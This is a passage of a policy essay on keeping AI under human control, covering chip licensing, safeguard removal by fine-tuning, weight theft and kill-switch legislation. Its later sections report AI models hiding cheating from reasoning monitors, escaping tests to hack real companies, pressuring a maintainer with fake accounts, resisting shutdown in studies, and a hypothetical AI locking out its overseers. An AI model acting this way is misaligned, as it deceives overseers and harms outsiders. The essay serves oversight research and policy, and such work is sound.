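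To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is behind each account, because a company can rent through intermediaries or spread its work across several providers. Cloud companies would therefore have to collect more information about all their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with China.

Congress may soon put more of this into law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill, whose text appeared on 8 December, would make companies track their chips and would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted when they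 wrote.

The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require chip tracking but let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks and "periodic" inspections, so the requirement could be strict or weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

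The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company, a member of the association, could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia is now imposing its own location checks on foreign cloud companies, which makes it hard to believe that the bill's requirements are infeasible.

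### Who holds the signing key?

Under an on-chip licensing system, whoever holds the key that signs licences decides which computers work. A government with sole control of the key could shut down a rival country's data centres, or those of a newspaper it disliked, by declining to renew their licences. Countries that import their chips would probably resist giving the United States that power. Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI inspections, cannot switch off a reactor.

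Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could share control. This helps, but the number of signatures required involves a trade-off, because chips stop working by default. With five governments, each holding one key, the choices are:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments that must collude to approve a forbidden run | Governments that can stop all the chips by refusing to sign |
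|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures makes improper approvals least likely, but it gives every government the power to shut down the others' computing. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise if the five are not close allies. Requiring licences only for very large training runs would also limit the danger of a shutdown. The flexHEG proposal includes a category of irrevocably allowed workloads, which could protect ordinary uses such as hospital systems.

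*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it gets a licence. Supporters and opponents pledge credits, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its pledges. Five supporters who pledge 4 credits each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 counts for 36. This makes it harder for a few rich participants to outvote many others. But the scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, and the paper treats the risk that the agent would manipulate voters as an unsolved problem.

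Accidents are a danger even if nobody abuses the key. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A mistake in a compulsory chip update could do similar damage, and engineers might not be able to reverse it if it affected the circuits that accept new updates. Losing the signing keys would be worse. Petrie warns that the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy. Encrypted backups in different places, which Petrie recommends, would reduce this risk but create more copies that someone could steal.

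The keys also have to outlast advances in codebreaking. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuit, which prevents tampering but also replacement. If someone broke the signature method, they could issue unlimited licences for every chip that relied on it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing circuits that use different methods, including some with no cryptography at all. One such circuit holds 10,000 secret bits and reveals 50 with each licence. After about 100 licences, or five years of normal use, an attacker would know half the bits and could guess the unknown bits of a licence in roughly a year. This protection lasts long enough for a chip with a short working life, but not for one kept running for decades.

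### Tampering

Owners physically possess their chips, so they can take their time attacking them. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software flaws, and existing security features can largely handle such attacks. A wealthy criminal group could also disturb a chip's voltage to make it skip a check, or work out secrets from its power use. A government could use specialised laboratories to edit individual circuits.

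Petrie's design makes that last attack expensive, because the attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of circuits on each chip without breaking the chip. Ansari agrees that even a government could not economically do this to thousands of chips one at a time. However, he doubts that circuits as small as Petrie's leave enough room for defences against the other attacks. The more serious danger from governments is sabotage at the design stage or in the factory, where one hidden flaw could affect every chip in a production run. Buyers could take apart and examine a random sample, but they might miss a subtle flaw.

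Complete protection is therefore unrealistic. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which evading the controls costs companies and criminals more than obeying them, and governments that tamper leave evidence that inspectors can find.

### How long the advantage could last

Chip controls give other countries a reason to make their own chips. For now, China remains far behind in quantity. Epoch AI's "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. If developers could do three times as much with the same computing capacity each year, a site with 7% of the capacity could match what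 Colossus 2 can do today in about two and a half years.

Huawei's chips are already in commercial use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says they handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (December 2026). Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation and that very loose ones let evasion continue. On-chip licences might provoke a stronger reaction than export bans, because a foreign government could switch off chips a country had already paid for.

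Developers may also depend less on large data centres. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the method can keep up with frontier training. Ansari thinks that if it can, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

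Governments can introduce location checks and a registry now, at low cost, and drop them easily if they prove useless. On-chip licences are harder to justify because they would take most of a decade to spread, and by then the few manufacturers they depend on may have foreign competitors. One option is to build metering and attestation into new chips soon, so that it is possible to prove what they have run, but leave out the ability to stop them until several governments agree on who would hold the keys. No government could switch off chips sold before that agreement.

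## Do safeguards built into models last?

Controls on chips would take most of a decade to spread, but a developer can build new safeguards into its next model within months. Only a few of these are hard to remove. Safeguards that run on the developer's servers don't restrict people who have their own copy of the weights.

### What travels with the weights

The most common safeguard is refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. It changes how the model answers but leaves most of the model's knowledge in the weights. Developers can also remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it (data filtering). Or they can train a finished model to lose some knowledge (unlearning) or to resist later changes (tamper-resistant training).

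| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens once someone else has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Further training can remove it |
| Data filtering | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Someone has to teach the model the missing material |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | In the weights | Further training can usually undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the developer's servers | The new holder can leave them out |
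| Account checks | On the developer's servers | They no longer apply |
| Staged access | In the developer's release plan | It is over |

Staged access lets a developer find problems while it can still fix them. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened access over the internet, and published the weights last, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI staff helped write.

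A developer could also choose something between open and closed release, such as publishing most of a model and keeping the rest on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Publishing a model in encrypted form is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any frontier model.

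### Safeguards added after pre-training

Researchers measure durability by training a finished model further and counting how long the safeguard holds, often in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams test the same kinds of method, the best last only several hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same estimate. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

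Ordinary refusal training can fail much sooner. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise it.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *TamperBench*, which tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models. They scored how fully each modified model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and excluded results where the model's score on a general test fell by more than 10%. All 21 models, including the five with special defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification.

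People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records might make it less safe without noticing.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data has worked much better. In the main experiment of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total, while a milder one used a small language model to identify and keep some harmless ones. Filtering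 added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, but no worse on unrelated subjects. The team then trained them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only by methods applied after pre-training. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid the protection from the other methods.

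That is a good result, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training text, and the longest test took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good material to train on. Even the harmless stand-in material and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, which might stop an individual but not a government.

Filtering also failed when testers gave the model a passage containing the answer. One of the methods applied after pre-training helped, but no model withstood both further training and a supplied passage. This is less serious when the information is easy to find, since a person could look it up without the model. Filtering seems to work better for specialised facts than for behaviour such as abusive language. It is hard to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

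Two studies in 2026 tried to improve on filtering. Both chose medicine as the subject to remove, because small models can learn enough of it to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents only weakened it to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

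Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed documents and also used some of them against the model. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

| Protection | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
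|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.1 million | 20× |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

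Filtering documents failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 3,000 times as many. Different measures may explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions, while Glarou and Jaggi checked how well a model predicted the words of medical articles, an ability that may recover before the model can answer medical questions properly. Neither measure shows how long a real weapons-related safeguard would last in a frontier model, which may have more than a hundred times as many parameters.

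Filtering lasts partly because it is hard to reverse, but this also makes mistakes hard to correct. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it targeted, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. If a developer later finds that a filter removed something valuable, it has to train the model again or supply the missing material with each request. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. This method tolerates more labelling errors than filtering does. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this kind of method only at small scale.

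Filtering also does little unless nearly every developer does it. Suppose ten developers publish similar models and each has an independent 90% chance of filtering its data well. The chance that at least one fails is about 65%, and anyone who wants the missing knowledge could then use that developer's model.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published four months later. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from a single site.

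OpenAI therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous a modified version could become. It trained copies of the model for biological, chemical and hacking tasks, and these did not reach the capability level it calls High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well.

This is a good way to decide on a release because it doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. But it can only cover the methods testers know about at the time. Comparing each model with those already available also lets risk rise gradually. If every release is 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original model.

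A published model's safeguards stay the same while the methods for removing them improve. Suppose a developer makes removal 20 times as expensive, as Glarou and Jaggi did. If the cost of retraining fell threefold a year, as the compute needed for a given capability may be doing, that advantage would be gone in less than three years. If hardware alone improved, by 1.3 times a year, it would last about 11 years. Developers should therefore assume that someone will eventually remove any safeguard in an open-weight model. The delay is still worth having if people use it to prepare, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

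### The case for openness

Researchers can study a model far more thoroughly if they have its weights, and some safety research is impossible without them. Having the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims without asking permission. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study what filtering does.

Open models can also help defenders. In 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

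Open weights make it harder for a few companies or governments to decide who can use AI, and they let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. Competition is also strong. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

Users can benefit from the fact that nobody can recall an open model. When the US government restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers cannot lose access to it this way.

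*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, argues that restricting access to open-weight models may undermine safety. Only 39 countries host large public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to get advanced AI that they can adapt and run themselves. The paper argues that if governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, and their use will go unmonitored. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

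The evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns chips and office software more than model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also points out that closed models are vulnerable to retraining if the developer sells it as a service, though the developer can check what customers submit and withdraw the service. The paper's proposed alternative, attestation and other hardware controls, is mostly not ready.

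The argument against banning open-weight models is strongest for models well behind the frontier, where a ban in one country would achieve little. It is weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous capability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK government estimate that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, and defenders can use those months to fix software. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Better filtering would be a natural place to start, because developers elsewhere could copy the methods.

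### Keeping the weights secret

A developer that does not publish its weights still has to stop people from stealing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
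| 2 | Professional opportunists | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Level 5 would require developers to do research on completely isolated networks, run models on hardware that never reveals the weights, and physically limit how much data can leave. Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could reach that level at the time, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

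When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its security against most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim it could stop sophisticated insiders or states that targeted it specifically, so it was well short of level 5. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular capabilities, but these recommendations don't show what level any developer has reached.

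Anthropic's measures included an early version of a limit on outgoing data, which works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. A model with a trillion parameters might take up a terabyte. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second needs to send only about 20 kilobytes a second, and at that speed a thief would need about 19 months to copy the weights. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could copy a different part from each and finish in six days, so the developer also has to limit the total sent by all servers and watch for unusual traffic.

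Secure hardware can keep a model's weights encrypted except while the model is running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that most of these systems still use ordinary processors, which ran the tested models about 12 times more slowly on average than AI chips did. Systems that use ordinary processors are therefore practical mainly for small models.

A single theft of a model's weights defeats every safeguard that the developer operates. The thief can run the model without filters or account checks, and the developer cannot see how the stolen copy is used or shut it down. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the thief can usually remove that quickly. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only safeguard that would take the thief much work to undo.

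The risk of theft grows with time and with the number of developers. If five companies each have a 2% chance per year of having a frontier model stolen, the chance that none does in 20 years is 0.98^100, or about 13%. AI could increase the yearly risk, because models with advanced hacking abilities may let ten people mount an attack that took 100 when RAND defined its levels. The same models could also help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

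Older weights lose much of their value as competitors catch up, so stealing a model that rivals will match in a few months may do limited harm. Security matters most for models that a company has judged too dangerous to release.

### Could mathematical proof replace testing?

Tests can only show that a safeguard survived the attacks someone tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes mathematical guarantees instead. Engineers would need three things: a mathematical model of how the AI system's actions affect the world, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification.

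Suppose an AI system chooses settings for a power grid. Engineers have equations for how current flows, and they can specify that no line may carry more than its limit. The AI system must supply a proof that each proposed setting keeps every line within its limit, and a small program rejects any setting without a valid proof. People then don't need to trust the AI system or understand how it works, as long as the checking program and the equations are right.

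This is much harder to do for a chatbot that answers biology questions. The specification would have to define what counts as helping someone make a weapon. The model of the world would have to cover what the user already knows, what else they can find and what they intend to do, and nobody has equations for any of that.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then.

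If AI can do the same for software, engineers could verify far more of the systems around a model, including the programs that guard its weights, check signatures and enforce its filters. This would make those safeguards more durable, because code proven to meet its specification in 2026 will still meet it in 2076, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Hardware doesn't always do so. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that leaked secrets in ways most proofs about software had not covered.

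Faster proofs do not help people decide what to prove. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises describe the world. Mathematicians mostly agree on their definitions, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Errors in the model of the world can also make the guarantee much weaker than it appears. If a proof puts the yearly risk of disaster at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the proof alone can't show that the true risk is below about 5%.

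Engineers also cannot yet prove much about what a frontier model will do with every possible request, because it has billions or trillions of parameters and nobody fully understands how they work together. Tse and colleagues list mathematical security boundaries as a promising idea that nobody has demonstrated at frontier scale. For now, proof is best suited to limiting what an AI system can do in well-understood settings such as power grids. Even there, the guarantee holds only if the system includes the checking program, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it.

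## Can people keep the power to monitor, correct and stop AI?

Built-in safeguards will sometimes fail, so people need to be able to step in while an AI system is running. They need to know what the system is doing and have a working way to change or stop it. Someone needs the authority to decide when to do so, and society has to be able to cope while the system is off. In late 2026, developers could generally switch off models on their own servers, but they were less sure of noticing a problem in time. No US law required them to keep the ability to intervene, as the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out in July.

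The slowest step has the most effect on how long it takes to stop an AI system. Suppose staff take six hours to notice a problem, three hours to reach someone who can authorise a halt, and one hour to stop every copy of the model. A shutdown switch that worked ten times as fast would only cut the total from ten hours to about nine.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A developer can have people or, more often, another model read this reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their monitor caught 95% of a model's cheating on coding tasks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it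 learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Google later did something similar by accident. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving much more than it was.

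Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy is easy to adopt, but it works only if every developer follows it and nobody repeats the mistake. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which would leave less text to read.

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 1,000 alarms a day, of which nine or ten are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the developer needs more than 20 full-time reviewers. The developer also can't safely let every alarm trigger a shutdown, because almost all of them are false.

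### Looking inside the model

Developers can also monitor the numbers a model's network computes while it works, which may reveal things the model doesn't write down. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team was having more success translating internal activity into ordinary text, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence, and it is now concentrating on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

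Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. The researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This result is useful even without a full explanation of the model, because it shows developers that their tests overstate how well the model behaves.

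A monitor of this kind needs checking again on each new model, because internal patterns differ between models and a monitor that worked on the last one may miss something in the next. Researchers also have few confirmed examples of serious deception on which to test the monitor.

### Models that left their tests

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, happened during one of the company's internal tests of hacking ability. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the case showed how flaws a model can exploit could surprise even top developers.

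Other companies then found similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026; Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

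In a separate and more worrying case, during a UK AI Security Institute test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its hacking safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not have improved as much as the results suggest.

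These incidents happened in tests that asked models to carry out attacks, so we can't tell from them how often a model would do this in ordinary work. But they show that developers can be wrong about whether a model is contained, and people are unlikely to use a shutdown procedure while they believe the model is attacking a simulation.

### Why an AI system might avoid shutdown

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people change it or switch it off and doesn't deceive them or interfere with the off switch. An agent pursuing a goal may have a reason not to be corrigible. Suppose its only goal is to finish a project, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds at most 90% of the time. If it can disable the switch, it improves its chance of finishing. An agent can have this incentive without valuing survival for its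 own sake, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the agent is running.

One partial solution is to give the agent the same score whether it finishes its task or gets switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent indifferent to the switch has no reason to keep it working, or to build one into any new system it helps create. Giving shutdown a higher score than finishing would instead give the agent a reason to get itself switched off.

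In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues suggest making the agent uncertain about what people want. A person's decision to switch it off then gives it useful information. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if people want it and costs 20 if they don't. The agent can go ahead, or it can let people stop the plan, in which case it scores zero. Its expected scores are:

| Agent's confidence that people want the plan | Goes ahead regardless | Defers to people who never err | Defers to people who err 10% of the time |
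|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

At 60% confidence, the agent does much better by deferring, but at 95% it does slightly better by ignoring people who make mistakes. This is a problem for keeping control for decades, because AI systems will probably become more confident, sometimes wrongly, while people find it harder to judge their plans.

### What models actually do

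Sceptics doubt that this reasoning applies to real systems. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Zador and LeCun argued that animals have a drive to survive because they evolved, and that intelligence alone does not produce one. Developers also train today's models to follow many kinds of instruction rather than pursue one fixed goal, and they can cut the power to the servers that run them.

Tests of whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down have given mixed results. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models simple tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, and the highest rate of interference in any version of the test was 97%. The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In *Self-preservation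 or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined an earlier version of the test and found that models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task.

Those models probably had too strong a drive to finish their tasks, rather than a drive to survive. This is good news for developers, who can train against it, but less comforting for someone trying to stop an agent in an emergency, who can't count on having worded its instructions perfectly. The original argument also never required a survival instinct, because it describes an agent that puts too much weight on its task.

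Newer models may be less likely to resist human control. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. No well-documented public case exists of a model in ordinary use preventing its developer from shutting it down. But models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so developers should have a way to stop a model that does not depend on its cooperation.

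### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main US proposal for a legal power to stop AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that they offer to others and that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model running, cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts.

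The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Some of the design is sensible. The response has to be proportionate, and the company must preserve the model's weights, so people can reverse a mistaken shutdown. The department must check that the company has obeyed. Every year, it must update the definitions of who and what the law covers, which could keep the cost threshold from becoming obsolete as training gets cheaper. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days,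 that counts as a refusal, and the company can go to a federal appeals court.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to other parties, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that a test is no longer "controlled" once the model attacks another company, but Congress could settle the question by extending the bill to internal models and any test that affects outsiders.

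An emergency order may also come too late, because the Secretary can issue one only after an incident has occurred, and the company has 15 days to report it. Requiring companies to report ongoing incidents within a few hours would make the emergency power much more useful.

The fines may also be too low. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, but a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If an order stopped all its services, the company would lose far more by obeying than by paying the fine. However, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

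In other respects the power is very broad. Software often does things its developer did not intend, so officials could describe many ordinary faults as a loss of control. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what would be shut off and when a shutdown would be justified. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the decision would currently belong to the Trump administration.

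The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. But the bill was still in committee in late November. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a similar measure, and members of both parties expected no action on AI, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Lieu will have to reintroduce the bill, but his chances should improve in January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

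### Other legal forms

Legislators can also give officials a halting power without specifying the switch, or require people to supervise the work as it happens.

| Legal form | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working way to stop released systems, and an authority who can order its use | May miss unreleased models; officials act after an incident |
| Emergency halting orders, as in the SAFE AI Act | An authority who can act quickly | Useless if the developer has no tested way to obey |
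| Required human oversight of automated AI research | People who follow the work and can object early | They may approve work they don't understand |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A way for the user to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" | Covers uses such as hiring and credit, not frontier models in general; mostly starts in December 2027 |

These four measures work better together. An emergency order depends on someone noticing the problem and on a switch that works. Only oversight of research targets the stage when a developer uses AI to build its next model, and a mistake at that stage could spread to every later system.

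### False alarms and sabotage

If an AI is easy to shut down, it is also easy to shut down wrongly. Nuclear reactors pose the same problem, so many have several sensors and shut down only when at least two agree. Suppose each of three AI monitors raises a false alarm on 1% of days and misses 5% of real emergencies. A company that halts its model whenever any monitor raises an alarm will do so wrongly about once every 34 days. If it waits for two of the three to agree, it will halt wrongly about once in nine years and miss only 0.7% of emergencies. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently, so they should not all be versions of the same model.

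A false alarm does less harm when the halt it triggers is short. US stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7%. They did so four times in March 2020, without anyone having to prove that disaster was coming. A developer could similarly pause an agent for an hour on moderate evidence and require much stronger evidence to keep it off for a week.

Attackers may also target the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the House bill. A switch could indeed cause a disaster if a hostile government used it to turn off a model that hospitals and banks relied on. The article also describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

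Both dangers are reasons to build the switch carefully. It should not depend on the network or passwords of the system it controls, and staff should be able to cut the power by hand. Since developers now use AI to write much of their software, people should write and check the switch's code themselves. Requiring two people to agree to a full shutdown would make sabotage harder, but either of them should be able to order a brief pause alone.

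### When stopping costs too much

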